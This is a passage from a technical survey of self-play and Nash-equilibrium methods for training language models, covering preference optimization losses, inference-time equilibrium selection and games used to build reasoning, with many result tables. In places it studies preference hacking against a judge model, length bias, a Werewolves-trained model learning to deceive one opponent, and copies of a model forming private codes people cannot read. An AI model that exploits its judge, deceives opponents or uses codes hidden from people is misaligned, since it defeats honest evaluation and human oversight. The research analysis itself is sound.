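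Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy exploits quirks of the preference model against one particular opponent. Their results also suggest a simpler failure, that training stopped well short of a best response. The policy's training objective was its win rate against the starting model, according to the training preference model, minus the KL penalty. An overfitted policy should do well on its own objective and badly elsewhere, but this one scored only 0.933 on its objective. Self-play and the best mixture, which were trained for other objectives, scored 0.981 and 0.986 on it.

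The matches give no sign of cycles between policies. The RLHF model beat self-play, self-play beat one of the weight-averaged models, and that model beat the RLHF model, but each win rate was only about 51%, with a sampling error of up to 2.3 points.

### Turning the ideal update into a loss

Later methods mostly replace the ideal update with a regression. In logarithms, the mirror descent step is

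log[π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)] = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z

The normalising constant Z is a sum over every possible answer, so practical methods have to avoid computing it.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) samples several answers to each prompt, uses them to estimate each answer's win rate P̂, and assumes that log Z equals η/2. It then minimizes

average of [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²

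The assumption would be exact if every answer won half the time. For the policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in the cycle with 0.8 majorities, log Z is 0.503 at η = 1, compared with the assumed 0.5. This error is tiny, but it grows with the step size.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) compares two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. The policy's implied probability that y beats y′ is

σ(log[π(y) / π_t(y)] − log[π(y′) / π_t(y′)])

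and a cross-entropy loss fits these probabilities to the observed preferences. In the classification by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, DNO differs from direct preference optimization (DPO) only in its opponent. DPO is a popular method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It measures progress from the fixed reference policy, while DNO measures it from the latest policy.

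Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) also works with pairs and adds a pull towards the reference policy. Liu and colleagues write its loss as

average of [h(winner, loser) − η/2]²

where h(y, y′) = log[π(y) / π(y′)] − (1 − ητ) log[π_t(y) / π_t(y′)] − ητ log[π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)]

This loss doesn't need to include win rates because the labels already reflect them. An answer that beats 70% of the current policy's answers is labeled the winner in 70% of its pairs. Over many pairs, the loss is smallest when h(y, y′) = η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)], which is the online mirror descent step.

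The argument requires both answers to come directly from the current policy. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues follow INPO in sampling five answers and keeping only the best and the worst. This gives clearer labels, but the loss generally no longer has its minimum at the step the theorems describe.

### COMAL under two judges

In the 2024 version of the COMAL paper, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 instructions. The same pairwise preference model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. COMAL's best version won 74.5% of comparisons with the starting model, 70.6% with DPO and 55.9% with iterative IPO, which uses INPO's loss without the pull towards a fixed reference. It won 51.3% against the better of two INPO runs. The test used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, so chance alone can move a result by about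 three points, and 51.3% isn't evidence of a lead over INPO.

The 2026 version uses larger models and 18 rounds. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues report head-to-head results under the training judge and scores on two standard benchmarks where GPT-4 is the judge:

| Model | COMAL's win rate against it (training judge) | AlpacaEval score (GPT-4) | Arena-Hard score (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
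| COMAL | – | 53.5 | 41.3 |
| INPO | 64.2% | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| DPO | 78.6% | 48.6 | 33.0 |
| Starting model | 90.4% | 25.0 | 21.3 |

COMAL had a clear lead over INPO and iterative IPO under the judge used in training. When GPT-4 was the judge, that lead shrank on AlpacaEval, and iterative IPO moved ahead on Arena-Hard. With Qwen2.5-7B, COMAL beat iterative IPO 56.9% of the time under the training judge but scored slightly lower than it on both GPT-4-judged benchmarks.

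Liu and colleagues reply that Arena-Hard compares every model with one fixed opponent, which isn't what COMAL optimizes for. They also used iterative IPO's best checkpoint but COMAL's last. The first point has some support, since DPO beat the starting model slightly more often than COMAL did (92.4% against 90.4%) yet lost to COMAL almost four times in five. But they don't report head-to-head matches under an independent judge, so readers can't use the table to separate the effect of the fixed opponent from that of changing the judge.

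The payoffs in these larger experiments came from averaging the win probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models, as a stand-in for annotators who disagree. No single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce such a mixture in general, but the mixture can't contain a Condorcet cycle either. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the first answer's lead under the two reward models. It wins more than half the time when

σ(Δ₁) + σ(Δ₂) > 1

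Because 1 − σ(Δ₂) = σ(−Δ₂), this is the same as Δ₁ > −Δ₂, or Δ₁ + Δ₂ > 0. The answer with the highest total score therefore beats every other answer, and the equilibrium is to always give that answer. A single learner that maximized the sum of the two scores would have the same target. The experiment compares training procedures but can't show whether handling cycles improves a model.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

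Wang and colleagues first tested their moving-magnet method on safety. They trained Gemma-2B for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts, using payoffs from a pairwise preference model. Separate models then judged the answers. A cost model, which gives safer answers lower scores, reported these averages on two sets of prompts:

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 |
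| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
| All prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

GPT-4o preferred the round 3 model to the starting model on 79.5% of safety questions and the starting model on 9.6%. For the version without self-play, the figures were 30.1% and 15.7%, with ties on the rest.

Training on all the prompts without self-play gave about the same result as the first round, which used a third of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on general preferences can overfit to its opponent, which fits the summarization result. However, their method replaces the opponent and the reference policy at the same time. In another comparison, keeping the reference fixed also made results worse, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model move further from where it started.

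Gains in general ability were small. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average on six hard benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0, but its score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

### More than one opponent

Wu and colleagues argue that one opponent is a poor stand-in for a varied population. In their n-player game, each policy tries to beat a group of others. The main version, TD-MNPO, uses past versions of the model as the group. Its loss compares the new policy's log-ratio for a pair of answers with a weighted sum of the past policies' log-ratios:

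log[π(y_w) / π(y_l)] − Σⱼ λⱼ log[π_{t−j}(y_w) / π_{t−j}(y_l)]

Here y_w is the winner, y_l the loser and λⱼ the weight on the policy from j rounds ago. Training moves this difference towards a target gap. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds on Gemma-2-9B-it, with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
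| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |

TD-MNPO leads INPO by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.2 on AlpacaEval. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, TD-MNPO answered one correctly (3.33%) and every baseline scored zero. Wu and colleagues present this one-problem difference as a sign of superior reasoning.

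The payoffs for TD-MNPO came from one scalar reward model, so they contain no preference cycles and no disagreement between annotators, and any gain must come from smoother training.

A second version comes closer to the original motivation by training three policies, each with its own reward model. This makes the game general-sum, and the convergence proof no longer applies. The three policies did about as well as the simpler version on AlpacaEval (56.0 to 59.6) and Arena-Hard (50.3 to 51.2), and better on MT-Bench (7.07 to 7.52).

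### Solving the game when the question arrives

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and solve a small game for each prompt. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, call their method Best-of-Nash:

1. Sample N answers from the base model.
2. Ask a preference model to compare every pair, and store the results in an N × N matrix P̂.
3. Find the mixture π with the best worst case by solving a linear program: maximize v subject to Σⱼ π(yⱼ) P̂(yⱼ ≻ yᵢ) ≥ v for every sampled answer yᵢ.
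4. Draw the reply from π.

With 64 answers, the second step takes 2,016 comparisons. A variant, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated optimistic updates and returns the average of the resulting policies, which is easy to compute because each policy is a list of N numbers.

The error bound depends on two quantities. ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the base model. C, the coverage, is the largest value that the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) can take for any policy π, where y is drawn from π. It equals one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely answer. Hosseini and colleagues prove that

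duality gap ≤ 3εC, provided that N ≥ 4C log(2/ε)

Nash Mirror Descent has the same bound with 5 in place of 3. If the base model has five equally likely answers and ε is 0.05, then C is 5, and 74 samples guarantee a duality gap of at most 0.75, or an exploitability of at most 0.375. For free text, the bound is too large to be informative. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, C is above 10²², while the duality gap cannot exceed 1.

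Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, because some games force a gap of at least εC/(2√2). In their construction, one answer narrowly beats all the others under the preference model. This is true in one possible world, but in another a second answer narrowly beats the first. The preference model gives the same output in both worlds, so any policy has to be wrong in one of them. Better algorithms therefore can't remove the dependence on C without extra assumptions about the preferences.

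The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 64 samples per prompt and 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each reply with a reference answer from the dataset, in both orders, and a draw counted as half a win. A simpler rule, Borda, picks the answer with the highest average win rate in the same matrix.

| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda |
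|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Choosing among 64 answers clearly helps, but solving the game improves on the Borda winner by at most three points, which is too little to detect with 100 prompts. The gain is small because the Borda winner beat every other answer in 73.8% of the sets of 64 that Hosseini and colleagues examined, so the equilibrium was to give that answer every time. Such winners are rare under the random rankings in Liu, Long and colleagues' theorem, but this preference model's choices are much more orderly.

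Hosseini and colleagues attribute the agreement to the data and don't treat it as proof that computing an equilibrium is unnecessary. The Borda rule has no guarantee in the remaining quarter of cases, but they don't report separately whether Best-of-Nash gives better answers there.

Best-of-Nash was also compared with ordinary best-of-N, which picks the answer with the highest reward score. Both selectors used the same 4-billion-weight model and the same training pairs, and chose among 128 answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt. Best-of-Nash had a win rate of 68%, compared with 64% for best-of-N and 47% for a random pick. Best-of-Nash may have done better because comparing two answers is easier to learn than scoring one. The test didn't include a Borda pick, so it can't show how much the equilibrium contributed.

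In a final test with Qwen3-0.6B, one pass of fine-tuning with Nash-MD raised the win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%. But fine-tuning is done only once, while the other two methods need 64 samples and 2,016 comparisons for every prompt.

### The consensus game

A language model can generate an answer to a question or judge whether a given answer is correct, and the two modes often disagree. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob et al., 2023) uses the equilibrium of a game to bring them into agreement.

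The players are a generator and a discriminator, both built from the same model. A coin toss decides whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer, and the generator picks one from a list of candidates. The discriminator sees the answer but not the result of the toss, and guesses whether the generator was supposed to answer correctly or incorrectly. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so they have the same interests.

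The players earn the full payoff with any code they share, even one in which a false answer signals "correct". Jacob and colleagues therefore start each player from the model's own probabilities and penalize movement away from them. Repeated updates then lead to an equilibrium near those probabilities, and the equilibrium probabilities rank the candidate answers. Suppose the generator gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, while the discriminator gives A a 30% chance of being correct and B an 80% chance. The discriminator favors B more strongly than the generator favors A, so the players settle on B.

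The method needs no training. Jacob and colleagues tested it on tasks such as reading comprehension and mathematics, where many questions have known answers, so accuracy doesn't depend on a model judge. On several benchmarks, LLaMA-7B with this ranking beat the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B. But the equilibrium only makes the two modes agree. If both favour the same wrong answer, playing the game makes the model more confident in it.

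### Did anyone measure exploitability?

The equilibrium guarantee covers every opponent, including ones that nobody has trained yet, but the preference-game studies mostly report win rates against a few chosen opponents:

| Study | Source of payoffs | Judge | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Pairwise preference model | PaLM 2 Large | Matches among 14 policies |
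| Liu and colleagues | Average of two reward models | The same average, and GPT-4 | Measured in a game with three answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairwise preference model | Cost model and GPT-4o | Measured in Kuhn poker |
| Wu and colleagues | One reward model per policy | GPT-5-mini | Defined but not measured |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Pairwise preference model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Bounded in theory |

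None of these studies froze a trained language model and then trained a new policy to beat it, as Timbers and colleagues did with poker-playing agents. The summarization study comes closest, because every policy played every other, but those policies weren't trained to exploit the winner. One of them was also a weak exploiter of the model it was trained to beat. It beat the starting model 94% of the time, while the RLHF model, which had a different goal, beat the starting model 99% of the time.

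The choice of judge also affects the results. In the summarization study, self-play beat the RLHF model 74% of the time on the training measure but 49% of the time when PaLM 2 was the judge. The training measure includes the KL penalty, which may account for part of the difference, but COMAL's lead also shrank under a new judge. Both results suggest that policies partly learn preferences specific to the model used to train them.

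Some apparent gains may also come from length, since model judges often favour longer answers. In the 2024 COMAL experiments, iterative IPO's answers grew rapidly while its win rate fell behind. Wu and colleagues use AlpacaEval's length-controlled score, where TD-MNPO's lead over INPO is much smaller than on Arena-Hard. Hosseini and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore length, but this may not remove the bias.

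Testing with an exploiter would have the same problem with judges. If the training preference model decided the matches, the exploiter could win by finding answers that this model overrates, and a high win rate would then reveal a flaw in the judge. To find out whether people can get better answers than the trained policy gives, researchers would need to show people the exploiter's winning answers.

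## Does playing games against itself make a model reason better?

A preference game needs a person or another model to judge which side won, but a program can work out the result of games such as tic-tac-toe and poker from their rules. Several research groups have had language models play these games against copies of themselves, then tested them on mathematics and science questions. Scores usually rise, but most of these models also learned from a stronger model's games or practised writing out their reasoning, so self-play may account for only part of the improvement.

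### Self-play without a game

Researchers also use the name self-play for a method that involves no game with rules. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, in which a model learns to tell the answers in a fine-tuning dataset from those of its own previous version. For each prompt x, SPIN takes the dataset's answer y, samples an answer y′ from the previous policy π_k, and maximises

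average of log σ(β log[π(y | x) / π_k(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x) / π_k(y′ | x)])

The new policy gives more probability to the dataset's answers and less to its predecessor's answers, then becomes the predecessor for the next round. After the first round, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as with DPO on 62,000 new preference pairs, and after the second it did better on most of the test sets.

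Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning, which researchers have used to teach robots from demonstrations. One player chooses a reward function r that separates an expert's answers from the model's, and the other chooses a policy that earns a high reward:

min over π of max over r of [average of r over the expert's answers − average of r over π's answers]

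If the size of r is limited, the inner maximum measures the distance between the two sets of answers. Training reduces this distance, which reaches zero when the model gives each answer as often as the expert does. SPIN therefore can't improve the model beyond the quality of the dataset.

Suppose the dataset gives the correct answer to a question 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. A model that starts out answering correctly 50% of the time will improve. But if it reaches 80%, it gives the correct answer more often than the dataset does, and the next round pushes it back down. Further rounds can't take the model past 70%, except by accident, and only better data can raise that target.

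Li and colleagues also find a source of instability. When the dataset's answer is no better than the model's, SPIN still tries to separate them, and nothing limits how large its implied reward can become. They add a penalty on the squared reward, with strength c. The best reward for an answer is then

r(y) = (1/c) × [π\*(y) − π(y)] / [π\*(y) + π(y)]

where π\* is the expert's policy. It always lies between −1/c and 1/c, and it shrinks to zero as the two policies come together. SPPO and INPO fit the same framework, but in those methods a preference model picks the good examples from the model's own samples, so the target isn't a fixed dataset.

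### One model in both seats

A game with rules has no dataset to act as a ceiling. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, train models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. One set of weights plays both seats, and the prompt tells the model which seat it occupies. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a game at random and start it.
2. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then an action. A program extracts the action and updates the game.
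3. At the end, the winning seat gets a reward of 1 and the losing seat −1. Both get 0 for a draw.
4. For each game and seat, update a running average of past rewards, b ← αb + (1 − α)R, where R is the new reward and α sets how slowly the average changes. The seat's advantage is R − b.
5. Make everything the seat wrote more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage.

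Nobody grades the reasoning itself. It becomes more or less likely only because it came before a win or a loss.

Each seat has its own running average because one player may be more likely to win. Suppose the first player wins 95% of the time. Without a baseline, training would reinforce nearly everything the first player writes, good or bad, and discourage nearly everything the second player writes. A single average over both seats wouldn't help, because in a zero-sum game it is always zero. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the separate averages are 0.9 and −0.9, so a win counts for only 0.1 for the first player but 1.9 for the second. Subtracting these averages removes a lot of noise without changing the average direction of training. In this example, the mean squared advantage drops from 1 to 0.19.

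When Liu and colleagues trained the model without these averages, they saw what they call thinking collapse. After 100 to 200 updates, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it replied with a bare action such as "bet". The rules of the game didn't prevent this because a bare action is still a legal move. The model's average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%, while in a run with separate averages it rose from 40% to 47%.

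*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested when the separation matters. Removing it from a model trained on Kuhn poker lowered the model's score on Leduc poker, which it hadn't practised, from 63.9 to 35.7 when it moved first and from 62.1 to 21.5 when it moved second. Removing the separation made little difference for a model trained on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players earn similar rewards.

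### How much comes from imitation?

Many models can't follow a game's rules well enough to learn from playing, so researchers often start by training them on games played by a stronger model. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the game Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it, while the defender tries to guess it first. In the paper's method, SPAG, the model first learns to imitate GPT-4's games, then goes through three rounds of self-play. In each round it learns from the winner's turns and a general instruction dataset.

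*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a shortage of games. A language model writes new ones within three fixed templates based on SPIRAL's games. Another model writes a second program for each game from the same rules, and the system rejects the game if the two programs ever give different results. The game writer isn't being trained, unlike a model that sets problems for itself. The system produced 26 new games, or 29 with the originals, and 336 variants. Qwen3-32B plays these games against itself, and a smaller model is trained to imitate the recorded play before it begins its own self-play.

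The three projects can be compared at the same two points, although their benchmarks differ:

| Project and model | Starting average | Imitation, no self-play | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAG, LLaMA-2-7B | 49.2 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| SPAG, Baichuan-2-13B | 54.2 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| SPIRAL, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
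| GameSmith, Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| GameSmith, GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For SPAG, the middle column includes an extra round of instruction data, which accounts for part of the gain. But this control had only one round of further training, while the final SPAG model had three. After one round of self-play, SPAG was ahead of the control by only 0.5 points on LLaMA and 0.3 on Baichuan. Cheng and colleagues credit the adversarial set-up, because models trained on 20 Questions and a city-guessing game scored lower. But self-play on 20 Questions, where the players aren't adversaries, added 1.4 points over imitation of that game, nearly as much as the 1.5 points added by the first round on Taboo.

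SPIRAL has the best evidence for self-play, since its models had no teacher and still did better on average than models trained to imitate 25,000 games by Qwen3-32B. But training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games. Kuhn poker is too small to contain much mathematics, so it seems more likely that training brought out reasoning the base model could already do but rarely wrote down. The small gains for the Llama and DeepSeek models fit this explanation, because both had already been trained to answer questions.

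Liu and colleagues looked for specific habits that carried over from games to mathematics, using GPT-4.1 to label 290 games and 46,792 solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These results are consistent with transfer, but working through cases is also common in mathematics, so the model might have done it without playing poker.

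In GameSmith, imitating a teacher accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained. The model needed the reasoning in the teacher's games, and its score dropped to 28.8 when it was trained on the same prompts with only the final actions. The choice of games over other problems mattered less. With the same teacher and number of tokens, the model scored 62.5 after training on the new games, 60.8 after training on ordinary reasoning problems, and 60.6 after training on SPIRAL's three games. For Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked better than the new games by 5.8 points.

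Variety helped too. With the number of recorded games held fixed, the average rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23. Variety also creates a problem for self-play, because a model that visits each variant only a few times can't build up a reliable running average for it. GameSmith therefore uses a baseline that shares information between variants:

b = (K × ȳ + κ × m) / (K + κ)

Here ȳ is the average reward from K other plays of the same game and seat in the current batch, and m is a prediction from the game's features, fitted to earlier batches. The constant κ, set to 4, controls the weight on the prediction. If four other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The system also subtracts an estimate of how good each position was, so a player gets less credit for winning from a strong position. With this baseline, self-play added 2.4 points to Qwen3-4B-Base.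 With SPIRAL's separate averages, self-play added 0.2 points, and two of the four models Li and colleagues tested scored slightly lower than before self-play.

### Transfer to teamwork and debate

Playing games might prepare a model better for working with other models than for solving problems alone. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which was already a reasoning model, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and small Hanabi. They then placed copies of it, with no further training, in two existing systems: MAD, where models debate an answer, and AutoGen, where they collaborate.

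| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate (MAD) | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Collaboration (AutoGen) | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks. MARSHAL's gains were larger in the two group settings, which supports the idea that it learned something about interaction. Results on individual benchmarks are noisier. The headline gain of 10 points on AIME in AutoGen amounts to three problems out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, MARSHAL scored 7.6 points higher than Qwen3-4B in debate but 4.5 points lower when working alone.

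### A copy or a fixed opponent?

If the benefit comes from an opponent that improves with the learner, a fixed opponent should work less well. Liu and colleagues trained models against two fixed opponents, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and Mistral-Small-3, and found that the models learned at first and then levelled off. They explain the plateau by comparing win rates. The model that trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384, while the self-play model always won about 51% against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

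The second figure is weak evidence of progress, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its recent self. It also doesn't show how easily a dedicated opponent could exploit the model. Gemini was still winning or drawing more than a third of the games at step 384, so the model training against it still had something to learn. The larger problem may have come at the start, when that model never won. If every reward is the same, the running average soon equals that reward and every advantage is zero.

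Yuan and colleagues found clearer signs of overfitting. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored 88.0 at that game when moving first, compared with 75.3 for a model trained by self-play, but it did worse than the self-play model at Connect Four and both forms of Hanabi. A model trained against a fixed poker expert scored zero in every game except Kuhn poker. It may have stopped producing valid moves, which would be a more basic failure than learning a narrow strategy.

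The opposite result comes from games with more players. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which four to six players with hidden roles form two teams. One is Werewolves, where villagers try to find the killers among them. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models. It then learned from game results in one of three setups: playing a single seat beside frozen copies of itself, every seat on one team, or every seat on both teams. In the first two setups, the opponent was always Gemma-3-27B, a larger model.

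| Training | Win rate, trained games | Win rate, held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Self-play, after 40 updates | 68.6% | 42.8% |
| Whole team, at its best | 80.3% | about 47% |
| Single seat, after 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Self-play kept pace at first, although the model had never played Gemma in training. It collapsed near update 90, when its responses ran to the length limit, and restarting didn't help. None of the single-seat runs collapsed. Unlike in SPIRAL's fixed-opponent runs, imitation had already made the learner competitive, so it both won and lost games from the start.

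The single-seat result on held-out games looks less impressive alongside the other runs. A repeat of the main run reached 81.4% on the trained games, but its held-out score peaked at 51.4% after 60 updates and fell to 38.1% after 180. Ten runs with a lighter recipe averaged 45.8% on the held-out games. In the main run, 60 further updates raised the trained score to 85.6% but lowered the held-out score to 44.7%.

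The choice of test opponent also favours single-seat training, because the single-seat model was both trained and tested against Gemma. He and colleagues also tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it hadn't played in training. Its win rate still rose from 40.8% to 57.2% when it had to find the hidden players, but stayed at 37.5% when it had to remain hidden. Against Gemma, its win rate in the hidden role had risen from 51.9% to 74.4%. The model seems to have learned to deceive Gemma in particular, a risk of training against a fixed opponent that Liu and colleagues had warned about. The self-play model might have done relatively better against a new opponent, but the study doesn't report that match.

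### When every game ends the same way

Self-play can also stall without a visible collapse. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on games played in free text, such as Don't Say It, where each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In a negotiation game, the average reward and the length of games grew normally, but the model's win rate against an outside opponent fell. Its games against itself had begun to end the same way almost every time. When this happens, the reward matches its running average, so every advantage is close to zero and learning stops.

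To detect this, they measure the variety of results by their entropy:

H = −[p_win log p_win + p_draw log p_draw + p_loss log p_loss] / log 3

H measures how evenly the three results occur, from 0 if only one ever occurs to 1 if all three are equally common. The DEPT method also keeps a fast and a slow running average of the rewards. When the two averages agree and H is low, DEPT raises the baseline for the common result and lowers it for the rare ones. A rare win then earns extra credit, which encourages the model to try something new.

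DEPT's baseline depends on how the game ended, so unlike an ordinary baseline, it changes the goal of training. This makes sense in games where identical results are a sign that the model is stuck playing poorly. But in tic-tac-toe, two perfect players always draw, and DEPT would treat their play as a stall and push them away from it.

Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DEPT won 56.7% of its games of Don't Say It against three commercial models, compared with 45.9% when trained with SPIRAL's method. In negotiation it won 32.4%, compared with 20.7% for MARSHAL's method, the best of the alternatives. DEPT raised the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 31.1 to 38.7, while SPIRAL's method raised it to 34.7. SPIRAL's own paper reported a gain of 10.5 points for the same base model, rather than 3.6, but it used different games and a different test procedure.

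In the same study, one model got better at a game without getting better at reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of GRPO, a standard method that scores each attempt against the average of its group. The model's win rate at the game Don't Say It rose from 3% to 42%, while its average reasoning score fell from 31.1 to 30.4. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same method raised the average reasoning score by 6 points.

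### Games that both sides can win

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, including people the model has never played. In a cooperative game, equilibria aren't interchangeable, so a policy that works with one partner can fail with another. Two copies of a model might settle on a private code in which "hat" means "book". They would understand each other and score highly, but a person who joined the game wouldn't understand the code, and the copies' high score wouldn't reveal the problem. Earlier researchers had seen self-play produce codes that people couldn't read.

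Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. They exchange messages, then each submits a secret proposal, and both get nothing if the proposals don't match. If the items are worth X to the first player and Y to the second after the division, the first player's reward is

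R₁ = X + λY

and the second's is Y + λX. Setting λ to 1 makes the game cooperative, 0 gives the original mixed game, and −1 makes it zero-sum. In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average rewards. They repeated this up to ten times and tested the models in 1,175 games with people.

| | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
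|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (maximum 19) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Mixed (maximum 10) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The model didn't switch to a private code. Ten rounds may be too few for one to develop, and the model began with ordinary English, which it shares with its human partners. It mainly learned to finish games. In the mixed version, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Among games that ended in a deal, scores with people didn't improve over the rounds. After training, 62% of cooperative games with people still ended in an outcome that could have been better for one player without making the other worse off.

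Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on a few hundred example games by GPT-4 produced most of the improvement in the cooperative game. The model scored 11.0 with people after this fine-tuning, and further training through self-play raised the score only to 11.7.

The zero-sum version did worst, even though it is the one the theorem covers. The model learned to reach deals with itself but didn't improve against GPT-4. In this version, a player who always claims every item either gets them all or gets no deal, so its reward is never negative. Refusing to compromise is therefore an equilibrium policy, and there is little reason to expect good players to reach deals. Liao and colleagues also changed the filter for this version to keep games that ended in a deal with zero reward, so the model was partly learning to agree, which the game doesn't reward.

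Another way to guard against private codes is to teach the model a shared convention before self-play. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a speaker names one feature of an object at a time until a listener identifies the object. The model first studies 15,000 dialogues based on calculations of what a rational speaker would say and how a rational listener would interpret it. Self-play then uses an update that accounts for how one player's change will affect what the other learns.

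### The opponent or the practice?

Self-play combines an improving opponent with reinforcement learning on results that a program can check. Comparing self-play with imitation can't separate the effects of the two, because imitation has neither. Runs against fixed opponents come closer, but their results conflict, and both Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues measured the effect on games, not on mathematics. SPIRAL measured reasoning and found smaller gains from fixed opponents than from self-play, but one of the fixed opponents was too strong for the model to beat at first.

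A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one through self-play and the other through an equal amount of single-player practice on puzzles or mathematics problems with checkable answers. None of these studies made that comparison. GameSmith came close, since its control model learned from ordinary reasoning problems, many of them in mathematics. Li and colleagues gave only the game-trained models a second stage of reinforcement learning, arguing that the annotated problems had no further use. But those problems came with correct answers, so a program could have rewarded the control model for solving them. Self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points in that study, and the same amount of practice on the problems might have added as much.

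## Can one model set the problems and another solve them?

Tic-tac-toe and poker have fixed rules, so a model that plays them can only practise the skills those rules require. In a setter-solver game, one player writes problems and the other tries to solve them. The solver gets a reward for correct answers, and the setter gets one for problems of useful difficulty. The same language model can play both roles with different prompts.

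### What the setter earns

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a setter reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. If s is the solver's success rate on a question, the setter earns

1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|

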